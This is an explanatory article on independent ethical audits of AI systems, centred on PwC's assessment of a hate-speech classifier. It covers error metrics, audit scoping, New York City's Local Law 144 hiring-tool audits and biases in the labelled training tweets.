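# Independent ethical audits of AI systems, tested on hate-speech classifiers

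## What is an independent ethical audit, and what does a hate-speech classifier do?

An independent ethical audit of an AI system is an impartial examination of the system's development, deployment and use against stated ethical criteria. In *Independent Ethical Assessment of Text Classification Models*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2021) define what they call an independent ethical assessment in almost the same way, and they tested one at the consulting firm PwC on a hate-speech classifier. A hate-speech classifier is a model that reads a text and scores how likely it is to be hateful. Online platforms use these models because people post far more than human moderators can read. The models sometimes flag harmless posts, which hurts the people who wrote them, and sometimes miss abusive posts, which hurts the people targeted.

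### What makes an examination an audit

*Conformity assessment* (2020), a shared vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines an audit as getting relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils specified requirements. The requirements have to be set first, because otherwise the auditor would not know what information to collect.

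Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, describe an ethical audit as a structured process that checks an organisation's past or present behaviour against moral principles or norms. They spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and went through one. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2021) accepts any predefined set of principles that is coherent and justifiable, whether it comes from the European Union, the OECD or the company itself. The auditor therefore doesn't have to settle which moral principles are right, but how much a good result means depends on how demanding the chosen principles are.

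An independent audit can use the same calculations as a developer's own testing. The two differ in who picks the tests and who decides what happens to a bad result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, describes how a company knows its system from the inside but has a conflict of interest, while outsiders may have no such conflict but often cannot see enough to judge the risk.

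An impact assessment is a more open-ended study of what a system might do and to whom. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by their output. An impact assessment typically produces a prioritized list of risks, while an audit must produce a determination, such as pass or fail. For a hate-speech classifier, an impact assessment might warn that speakers of a minority dialect could have harmless posts removed. An audit would need a criterion, such as that the classifier flags harmless posts in that dialect no more than two percentage points more often than other harmless posts, and would report whether the classifier meets it. Some writers, however, count risk assessments as a type of audit.

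An audit can lead to certification, which in the ISO/IEC vocabulary is a third party's statement that something has fulfilled the requirements. An audit that finds the requirements unmet can still be a good audit, but it does not result in a certificate.

### First, second and third parties

Auditors also sort audits by who does them. The usual scheme comes from industrial quality control, and the American Society for Quality's guide *What Is Auditing?* explains it in terms of a supplier and a customer.

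- In a first-party audit, an organisation's own employees examine its work, but they have no stake in the results for the area under review. The PwC assessment was of this type, because one PwC team examined a model that another PwC team had built.
- In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier, or hires someone to do it. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) gives the example of a public body that wants a bias audit of an AI product it is buying. A newspaper that paid a testing firm to check a moderation service before signing up for it would be doing the same.
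- In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of both supplier and customer. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, academic researchers working mostly in Germany, sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, among them OpenAI's and Amazon's, and analysed the answers.

Sources define these labels differently. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) reserves "first-party" for developers who check their own work, which would make the PwC assessment second-party. Sources also differ on how to label an audit by a consultancy that a platform hires to examine the platform's own classifier. ISO/IEC would call this first-party if the platform controls the work. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, would call it second-party, because there is a contract with the developer. Lam and colleagues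 would accept the consultancy as an independent third party, even though the platform pays the fee, if strict safeguards against conflicts of interest were in place. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it "external" and reserves "third-party" for auditors whom the organisation did not hire.

People disagree about whether a Berlin-style test from outside counts as an audit. *Outsider Oversight* notes that by convention the word "audit" does not cover work by journalists, academics and non-profits, even though that work has been useful in exposing faults.

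This matters more now that lawmakers want to require such checks. In September 2026, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the American non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, described proposals with roughly the same name that range from audits of single uses to a government body that would approve AI systems before release. Readers of an audit report learn more from who paid for the audit, who chose its scope and what the auditors could see than from what it is called.

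### What "independent" means

The PwC team took its idea of independence from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for people who audit the organisation that employs them. The IIA's *2017 Attribute Standards* define independence as freedom from conditions that threaten the ability to do audit work without bias. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) keep this idea but replace "threaten" with "may impair".

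The definition concerns the conditions under which auditors work, so an employee can meet it. The obstacles listed in the 2017 standards are personal conflicts of interest, limits on scope, restricted access to records and staff, and too little money. Under the standards, auditors are also presumed to have lost their objectivity if they assess an activity they were responsible for within the previous year. The remedy is mostly to have the head of internal audit report to the board and not just to the managers whose work is under review.

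ISO/IEC instead defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. It treats impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome, as a separate property. By that standard, a PwC employee could be impartial about a PwC model, and even independent of the team that built it, but not independent of PwC. The word "independent" in the title of the PwC paper is therefore fair in the internal auditors' sense, but would mislead anyone who took it in the ISO/IEC sense. Knowing how auditors behave when their employer or client dislikes a finding requires evidence beyond either definition.

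### One comment's way through a moderation system

Suppose someone posts "I am a Muslim person, ask me anything", one of the harmless test sentences in the PwC assessment. The PwC classifier first turns each word into a list of 300 numbers, which an earlier model derived from how people use the word across a very large collection of web text. A small neural network then combines these lists into a single score between 0 and 1. The classifier produces only this score and does not remove the post.

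The platform decides what to do with the score by setting thresholds. Suppose it removes everything that scores 0.9 or more, sends everything from 0.6 up to 0.9 to a human reviewer, and leaves the rest alone. If the comment scores 0.62, a reviewer reads it, sees that it is harmless and leaves it up. A second platform has no reviewers and removes everything that scores 0.5 or more, so it removes the same comment with the same score, and the writer can only appeal. An audit of the model alone would give both platforms the same result.

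Human review can also harm the people who do it. Platforms often outsource the work, and *Lost in Moderation* cites reports of workers who view distressing material for as little as $1.80 an hour and suffer serious mental health problems.

Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, describe the move from keyword filters to classifiers trained on thousands of human-labelled posts, and then to large language models that receive the written policy along with the post. With a language model, a platform can change its rules by editing the policy instead of relabelling a dataset. But small changes in the policy's wording can alter decisions about the same post, as *Case as Judge* (2026) also warns, so the prompt needs auditing too. The PwC model is of the older kind that learns from labelled posts, and its developers trained it on a laptop. According to Hutchinson (2026),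 in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, Meta says AI was doing half of its content review by June 2026.

The newer systems still compare a score with a threshold. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Meta. The model takes the instructions, the policy and the content as input, and returns a probability *p* that the content breaks the policy. The system flags the content if *p* ≥ *τ*, a threshold that engineers choose on a set of labelled examples so that the errors stay within a target.

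### Counting the errors

An example with 1,000 invented comments shows what such targets mean. Of these, 100 are hateful and 900 are harmless, and the classifier flags 125 in total.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this a confusion table, and all the common measures are calculated from its four inner cells. The last column below gives the same measures after the platform lowers its threshold, assuming the classifier then catches 90 of the hateful comments but also flags 90 of the harmless ones.

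| Measure | Meaning | First threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all comments that it gets right | (80 + 855) / 1,000 = 93.5% | (90 + 810) / 1,000 = 90% |
| Precision | Share of flagged comments that really are hateful | 80 / 125 = 64% | 90 / 180 = 50% |
| Recall | Share of hateful comments that it catches | 80 / 100 = 80% | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless comments that it flags | 45 / 900 = 5% | 90 / 900 = 10% |
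| False negative rate | Share of hateful comments that it misses | 20 / 100 = 20% | 10 / 100 = 10% |

Recall and the false negative rate always add up to 100%, so they give the same information. Precision and the false positive rate are easier to confuse. Both depend on how many harmless comments the classifier flagged, but they divide by different totals, so more than a third of all flags can be wrong even when the false positive rate is only 5%.

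Accuracy is the least useful number here. A program that never flagged anything would get all 900 harmless comments right and score 90%. The classifier at its lower threshold gets the same score, even though it catches nine in ten hateful comments.

Published claims often omit the figures needed to fill in the table. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Meta answered complaints from its own staff about wrongful removals by stating that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more actual violations. That may well be true, but both figures are relative to a human baseline that Meta's statement does not include, so nobody can work out from them how many harmless posts the systems take down or how much abuse they leave up.

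Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on any one threshold, and they usually choose the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The two columns of the table above would be two points on it. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for pure guessing.

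For instance, suppose a classifier gives three hateful comments scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.6 and 0.2. The hateful comment scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a hateful and a harmless comment, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If every score were halved, the order and the AUC would stay the same, but a platform with a threshold of 0.5 would no longer flag any of these comments. AUC measures how well a model ranks comments, so an auditor who wants to know what happens to users also needs the error rates at the threshold in use.

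Liu and colleagues found that when language models reason in writing before they answer, their scores bunch up near 0 and 1, because the models have usually reached a conclusion in that reasoning before they give a verdict. Moving the threshold therefore changes little. One of their remedies is to have the model reason about the same post several times and average the results.

### Speakers and targets

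A false positive harms the speaker, who loses a harmless post if the platform acts on it, while a false negative harms the target, whose abuser carries on. *Lost in Moderation* calls a high false positive rate over-moderation and a high false negative rate under-moderation. In the example, if the platform removes whatever the classifier flags, the lower threshold removes ten more hateful comments and 45 more harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad one thinks each harm is, which the formulas in the table don't measure.

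Missed hate speech and wrongful flagging often harm the same people. The five services in *Lost in Moderation* missed veiled hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and wrongly flagged slurs that members of a group had reclaimed. A gay man could have a joke about himself removed and still receive abuse that the classifier missed. An auditor who reports that a classifier is "biased against" a group therefore also needs to say which error it makes.

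Many classifiers receive only the text of a post and no information about its author, although the prompt that Liu and colleagues describe includes the account's name, biography and stated country. A post that mentions Muslims may come from a Muslim, a friend or someone who hates them. An auditor who sorts posts by the group they mention therefore measures how the classifier treats a topic, and only indirectly how it treats speakers from that group. Tests on dialect, such as African American English, come closer to measuring how it treats the speakers themselves.

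### Hate speech, toxicity and offensive language

All of these numbers depend on someone first deciding which comments are hateful. People disagree about that, partly because they confuse related ideas.

*Lost in Moderation* treats hate speech as discrimination carried out through language that works to deny its targets equal opportunities and rights. It is typically directed at a group, or at a person as a member of one. Toxicity is a broader category, and a common definition covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make people leave a discussion. Offensive language, such as swearing or a personal insult, can be toxic without being hate speech. For example, "you are a complete idiot" attacks a person, but not as a member of a group.

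Hate speech can also be polite. One example in the paper, taken from a research dataset, claims in a dry, academic tone that people's worth depends on how much melanin is in their skin, without using a slur or naming a group. Conversely, a post that quotes a slur to object to it isn't hate speech. A classifier that has mostly learned to spot rude words will misclassify both.

The choice of definition can change an audit's results even when the classifier stays the same. If 30 of the 45 harmless comments flagged in the first table were crude personal insults, and the classifier let another 20 such insults through, the results would depend on the policy. Under a hate-speech policy, the 30 are false positives and the 20 are correct decisions, but under a toxicity policy the 30 become correct and the 20 become misses. Precision then rises from 64% to 88%, the false positive rate falls from 5%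 to under 2%, and recall drops from 80% to 73%.

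## What does an assessment cover, and who sets its scope?

By 2021, people who wanted to assess an AI system could use general checklists of ethical requirements or narrow technical measures of particular faults. Singh and colleagues at PwC saw a gap between the two. A checklist may require a hate-speech classifier to treat groups fairly without giving any way to measure this, while a bias measure doesn't show which requirement it bears on or how much of that requirement remains untested. The team tried to close the gap by taking an existing checklist and finding measurements for its items.

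*The algorithm audit* (Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, 2021) describes earlier proposals for auditing algorithms as either too general to put into practice or too focused on technical notions of fairness and transparency to consider everyone affected.

### From a checklist to measurements

The PwC team's checklist was the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), which has seven requirements. An expert group set up by the European Commission published it in 2020 so that organisations could assess their own systems.

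| ALTAI requirement | What the PwC team did |
|---|---|
| 1. Human agency and oversight | Nothing |
| 2. Technical robustness and safety | Measured the classifier's performance on test tweets, and discussed attacks on the model without testing any |
| 3. Privacy and data governance | Noted that the training data were public, and ran no test |
| 4. Transparency | Used two software tools that estimate which words drive a score |
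| 5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Looked for bias in the training data, in the word vectors (embeddings) and in the classifier's scores |
| 6. Societal and environmental well-being | Judged the carbon footprint of training negligible |
| 7. Accountability | Nothing |

Three of the five measuring steps therefore address the fairness requirement. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their process doesn't cover every requirement in ALTAI, and it covers the others only partly. For example, ALTAI's transparency requirement includes traceability, explanation and open communication, but the team tested only explanation.

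The team measured only what an auditor can calculate from a model and its data on one computer. It left out oversight and accountability, which depend on the organisation that runs the model, including whether a moderator can overrule a score, who answers an appeal, and who can switch the classifier off. To examine these, an auditor has to read procedures and talk to people, which requires a working moderation system.

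The team also didn't judge whether the measured results were good enough. An accuracy of 88% "addresses" the second requirement, but the team set no minimum, so 70% would have addressed it just as well. The PwC assessment only partly meets the standard of Lam and colleagues, who expect an audit to reach a determination, because it links numbers to requirements without specifying which numbers would satisfy them.

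### The classifier and its results

The model is small and represents each word as a list of 300 numbers from GloVe, a ready-made set of word vectors from Stanford University. Each word's list is fixed, so "gay" has the same numbers in an insult as in a self-description, and the classifier's later layers can distinguish the two uses only from the neighbouring words.

Those layers form a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors along its input. This one has 32 detectors, each spanning 17 words. Each detector has 17 × 300 = 5,100 adjustable weights, for a total of 163,200. The next layer keeps only the strongest of every four neighbouring responses, and the last two layers, with 25 units and one unit, combine these into the score.

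The developers trained the model on 34,220 English-language tweets from two public datasets. The assessors tested it on another 3,803 and printed these results:

| | Harmless | Hateful | Plain average | Average weighted by class size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 1,031 | 2,502 | 3,803 | 3,803 |
| Precision | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Recall | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| F1 score | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

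In the harmless column, recall is the share of harmless tweets that the classifier did not flag, and precision is the share of unflagged tweets that were harmless. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low.

The class sizes contain a mistake, since 1,031 and 2,502 add up to 3,533, which is 270 short of the stated total of 3,803. Swapping two digits in the first figure, to make it 1,301, gives the stated total.

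The precision figures support the correction. If there were 1,301 harmless tweets, a recall of 0.92 means that the classifier did not flag about 1,197 of them. It also failed to flag about 325 of the 2,502 hateful tweets (13%). The precision for harmless tweets should then be 1,197 / (1,197 + 325) = 0.79, which agrees with the printed 0.78 after allowing for rounding in the recall figures. With 1,031 harmless tweets, the same calculation gives 0.74, and rounding cannot explain the difference from 0.78.

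With the corrected total, the printed figures determine the whole confusion table to within two or three tweets per cell:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 2,165 | 337 | 2,502 |
| Harmless | 110 | 1,191 | 1,301 |
| Total | 2,275 | 1,528 | 3,803 |

So the classifier wrongly flagged about one harmless tweet in twelve and missed about one hateful tweet in seven. The misprint doesn't affect the 88% accuracy, but someone who relied on it would count about 80 wrongly flagged tweets instead of 110. For comparison, a program that flagged every tweet would be 66% accurate, because two-thirds of the test tweets are labelled hateful.

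### What the PwC team did not examine

Singh and colleagues include deployment and use in their definition of an independent ethical assessment. But their first-party assessment covered a proof of concept, so there was no deployment or use to examine, and no removed posts or appeals. The paper doesn't give the threshold used for the performance table, although a platform would have to justify that setting to its users.

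The assessors also received all their test tweets already labelled. If the labellers had consistently mislabelled some kinds of tweet, the classifier could make the same mistakes and still score well.

More surprisingly, the team never reported whether the classifier scored harmless tweets about gay people too high. They had found "gay" over-represented in hateful tweets when they counted identity terms in the training data, and had warned that this could lead to false positives. But when they tested the classifier's scores, they compared only men with women and Muslims with Christians.

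A colleague's prototype is still a useful test case for a proposed audit process, because it comes with access to the training data and word vectors, which outsiders who test commercial services seldom get. But the results are evidence about the method, and they give little reason to trust or distrust any moderation system in actual use.

### Decisions before the testing starts

The auditor of a hate-speech classifier, or whoever hires the auditor, has to decide which criteria to use, which groups to compare, what counts as part of the system, what evidence to accept and who will receive the report. Laws often leave much of this open. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that "audit" in a legal text can mean anything from a self-assessment to a rigorous review by independent bodies with access to the data.

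*Making Algorithms Public* (2024), which discusses four attempts to audit algorithms, calls the scoping of an audit "contestable, negotiable, and political". For example, a platform that uses a hate-speech classifier may want auditors to test only the model, because that keeps its thresholds and appeals process out of the report. A group that represents people who receive abuse may want the auditor to start from users' complaints, and may care less about wrongly removed jokes than a free-speech organisation would.

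Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, make scoping a separate stage of an internal audit, followed by mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Nearly everything the PwC team did would fall under testing.

During scoping, the auditors read the product team's plans and statement of ethical principles, list the intended uses and look at how similar products have fared, but they hardly examine the system itself. They then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which identifies possible harms and rates their severity. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and people from marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, since developers often can't see their own assumptions.

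In the mapping stage, the auditors record who in the company did what. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering technique for listing the ways a design could fail and ranking them, so that later tests focus on the biggest risks. Such an analysis might well have led the PwC team to follow up the warning about "gay" from its data step when it tested the classifier.

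The depth of an audit depends on how the system is used. Raji and colleagues imagine a consultancy with two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, where a failure would annoy some customers. The other wants a tool to screen for child abuse, where an error could lead to a death or break up a family. Even classifiers with identical code can need audits of different depth, for example if one hides rude comments under cookery videos and another sends its flags to the police.

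The framework is limited as a model for independent audits. In the worked example, the criteria are the company's own five principles. The process also begins only after someone has decided to audit a given system, and Raji and colleagues leave that decision aside, so a company could follow all five stages faithfully and never submit its riskiest classifier for audit.

Brown and colleagues base an audit's scope on the people affected. They start with the audit's purpose. A regulator may want to know whether a system meets a legal standard, a vendor or buyer may want to control its risks, and a member of the public may want to decide whether to deal with the company. The auditor then describes the context, including how the organisation uses the output and how it chose any cutoff, and lists everyone with an interest in the result. The auditor next applies 13 metrics, including accuracy, societal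 bias, explainability and the potential for abuse. Finally, a relevancy matrix records how much each metric matters to each interest.

Part of a matrix for a hate-speech classifier might look like this (the ratings are invented):

| Metric | Writer's interest in being heard | Target's interest in living free of abuse | Human reviewer's interest in a bearable job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High | High | Medium |
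| Societal bias | High | High | Low |
| Stability under small changes, such as a misspelt slur | Low | High | Low |
| Explainability | High | Low | Medium |

Suppose misspelling a slur gets it past the classifier. The auditor marks the classifier down for stability, and the matrix shows that this is a serious problem for targets but a small one for writers. A classifier that nobody can explain has roughly the reverse effect, because a writer who appeals needs to know what to argue against. Singh and colleagues mention the matrix as something an assessment could use, but they did not fill one in. They measured several of the properties in its rows but did not include the affected groups that make up its columns.

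Someone still has to choose the ratings, and the people listed in the columns would choose differently. Brown and colleagues call their proposal a sketch and say that the ratings need standard rubrics that don't yet exist. They also count only negative impacts, because those are what regulators mainly want to limit. This approach is poorly suited to a hate-speech classifier, whose purpose is to reduce harm that other people cause. Compared with no moderation, a missed insult isn't damage done by the classifier, and the abuse it removes is a benefit that the audit would leave out. The auditor therefore has to say what the classifier is being compared with, such as human reviewers or an older filter, before calling an error rate harmful.

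The framework of Raji and colleagues can be used together with the matrix of Brown and colleagues, although Brown and colleagues consider the framework too general to use without further guidance. The framework's scoping stage produces the list of affected people and harms that the matrix needs, and the matrix gives auditors a way to judge the results of the framework's testing stage. Both depend on an auditor who is free to set a wide scope.

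### A scope set by law: hiring tools in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring, not speech, but it is a public test of letting the law set an audit's scope. The city council passed it in 2021, and when it took effect in July 2023, New York became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must get an independent audit every year, post a summary online and notify the candidates.

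The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by American regulators, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the ratio it publishes is very low.

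The audit that New York requires for hiring software does not cover age or disability. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers from Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society, notes that the first American case of algorithmic hiring bias, settled in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants.

The prescribed calculation can also miss bias. For tools that give candidates a score, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias, because the groups' scores may differ elsewhere on the scale. They work at Holistic AI, a company that carries out such audits. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, but the ten highest scorers are all men. The ratio of the two shares is 1, which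 indicates no disparity, but an employer who interviews only the top ten will interview no women.

The rules define the ratio precisely but are vague about most other things. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that they leave the auditor, or some future standards body, to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is difficult because most employers lease their tools. The vendor holds the model and its training data, but the law puts its duties on the employer.

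Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies using the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their decision-making. Under a similar law for moderation, a platform could avoid an audit by saying that its classifier only advises human reviewers, while a competitor using the same model had to undergo one.

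For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as job seekers might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer without a report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was out of scope, or might be hiding a bad result. They call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

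Only nine of 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet people in the auditing business, interviewed for a companion study, said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that line. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. *Null Compliance* cannot prove that employers held back bad results, but they had a motive to. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a much costlier federal discrimination case. The reports also left out about a fifth of the ratios, which the rules allow for groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for indigenous people.

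The documents were of little use to their intended readers. Trained students often couldn't find them within half an hour, and no report explained its figures well enough for a job seeker to act on them.

Enforcement did not make up for the weak design. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) describes a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. They also called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

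Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Their firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. They add that the department took its 32 companies from lists of employers already known to have published an audit. Its check therefore could not have caught an employer that published nothing.

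*Null Compliance* interpreted the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the comptroller's office concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it. The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about.

That may be changing. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a department with a new commissioner, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. More inspectors could catch sloppy audits and missing notices, but they could not require an employer to test for age bias, and they would still have to argue with each employer about whether its tool was in scope. *Null Compliance* recommends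 avoiding that argument by defining the scope by what a tool does, so that any software that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, however much weight the employer claims to give it.

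## What can the training data reveal?

A hate-speech classifier tends to repeat the judgements of the people who labelled its training texts, including the bad ones. An auditor who has the training data can look for problems in it before running the model. Wich, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets*, point out that these datasets differ in platform, sampling, collection strategy and labelling scheme, and that earlier surveys compared them only superficially. The auditor therefore needs to know where the texts came from, how the collectors picked them, who labelled them, what instructions the labellers got, how far they agreed, and whether anyone changed the labels afterwards.

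Singh and colleagues had the PwC classifier's training data but reported little about it beyond naming the two public sets of tweets. One comes from Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues' *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017). The other is the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), from Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues' *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (2019). Both teams described their methods and released their data, so an outsider can redo much of this part of the audit.

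### How the collectors found the tweets

Hate speech is rare in a random sample of posts, so collectors search for it deliberately. Davidson and colleagues started with Hatebase, an online list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They searched for these terms and found 33,458 Twitter users, whose timelines contained 85.4 million tweets. From these, they drew a random sample of 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. This method excluded any hateful tweet that used no listed term. It also let in some harmless tweets, because the list includes "bird" and "charlie".

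To build OLID, Zampieri and colleagues collected tweets using searches that often turn up abuse, such as "she is", "gun control" and replies to the news site Breitbart. Half of the tweets came from political keywords, including "MAGA" and "antifa". They wanted about 30% of the dataset to be offensive, so they dropped "they are" after a trial in which only 6% of the tweets it found were offensive. The proportion of abuse in such a dataset is therefore a design choice, and it usually differs from the proportion on a real platform.

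Collecting data by searching for abuse, instead of sampling at random, can make classifiers look better than they are. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that published scores on popular datasets fell a lot under more realistic conditions. The problem was most noticeable in datasets built this way, and worse in datasets with more implicit abuse.

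A few prolific authors can also distort a dataset. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, examined a widely used set of about 16,000 tweets labelled "racist", "sexist" or "non-hate". They could still download 14,949 of them. Eight users had written all the racist tweets, and one of them had written more than 90%. Two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets.

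If the developers split such a dataset at random, the same few people's tweets end up in both the training and the test set. The classifier can then score well by recognising how those people write. Published classifiers had reached F1 scores of about 93% on this dataset. When Arango and colleagues tested on users whose tweets were not in the training set, and corrected some errors in the original experiments, the scores fell below 44%.

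An auditor of the PwC classifier could not easily run the same check. The public Davidson file contains no author names, and the OLID team deliberately stored no user data. The Davidson tweets come from the timelines of tens of thousands of people, so a single dominant author is less likely there. Nobody can confirm this from the public files, however. Arango and colleagues asked Davidson's team for author information and got it. The organisers of another dataset refused, partly for privacy reasons and partly because they thought hate-speech detection should be about language, not users.

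### What the labellers had to decide

Davidson and colleagues paid workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower to sort each tweet into one of three categories: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. They defined hate speech for the workers as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that aims to derogate, humiliate or insult its members. They also told the workers to consider the context, and warned that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. At least three workers labelled each tweet, and the researchers used the majority label.

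The OLID labellers had a different task. They first decided whether a tweet was offensive, which covered insults, threats and any profanity. If it was, they recorded whether it had a target and, if so, whether the target was an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation. One of the paper's examples of an offensive tweet is from someone who uses a swear word to say they are overjoyed that the worst experience of their life is over.

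Both papers report high agreement. CrowdFlower gave the Davidson labels an agreement score of 92%, but most of the tweets were plainly offensive, and the workers agreed much less about hate speech. A majority of a tweet's labellers chose "hate speech" for more than 5% of the sample, but all of them did so for only 1.3%. At least one worker disagreed on over three-quarters of the tweets labelled hate speech.

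Zampieri and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83 for OLID. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. This value comes from a trial in which five annotators labelled 21 tweets, and it covers only whether a tweet was offensive. In the actual labelling, the first two crowd workers agreed on all three levels about 60% of the time, and a third worker settled the rest.

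Davidson and colleagues also found labels that looked like mistakes. One tweet labelled as hate speech was a complaint about a racist team name, and the labellers had probably noticed the name and skimmed the rest. More systematically, labellers tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive. A majority vote can correct one labeller's mistake, but it preserves a judgement that most labellers share.

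### What the PwC classifier learned to call hateful

The PwC classifier has only two classes, hateful and not hateful, so someone must have merged the original labels. Singh and colleagues do not describe how, but readers can work it out from the counts. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate-speech classifiers, gives the totals for the released Davidson data, which has 19 fewer tweets than the version in the original paper. The OLID figures are for its training set.

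| Source | Original label | Tweets | Class in the PwC data (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Hate speech | 1,430 | Hateful |
| Davidson | Offensive, not hate speech | 19,190 | Hateful |
| Davidson | Neither | 4,163 | Not hateful |
| OLID | Offensive | 4,400 | Hateful |
| OLID | Not offensive | 8,840 | Not hateful |
| Total | | 38,023 | 25,020 hateful, 13,003 not hateful |

The PwC paper reports 34,220 training tweets and 3,803 test tweets, which also add up to exactly 38,023. If the developers merged hate speech with everything offensive, 65.8% of the combined data would be hateful, the same share as in the PwC test set. The 2,502 hateful tweets in the test set are exactly a tenth of the merged hateful class. A tenth of the other class, rounded up, is 1,301, further evidence that the 1,031 in the PwC results is a misprint.

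The paper's figures for identity terms provide another check. Removing the test tweets from the merged classes leaves 22,518 hateful and 11,702 not-hateful tweets for training. According to Singh and colleagues, "gay" appears in 0.3864% of the hateful training tweets and 0.1282% of the others. With these class sizes, that is almost exactly 87 and 15 tweets. The percentages for all twelve terms in their table convert to whole numbers in this way, which would be very unlikely if the class sizes were wrong. The merge is still an inference from the counts, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits them all.

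Only 1,430 of the 25,020 "hateful" tweets, about 6%, were therefore labelled "hate speech" in the original data. A more generous count, which includes the 1,074 OLID training tweets that insult or threaten a group, raises the share to 10%. Zampieri and colleagues write that many such tweets match the usual understanding of hate speech, and *SOLID* (2020), which introduces a larger successor to OLID, calls this category hate speech. The other 90% includes insults to individuals, crude everyday language and 524 OLID tweets that swear at nobody in particular.

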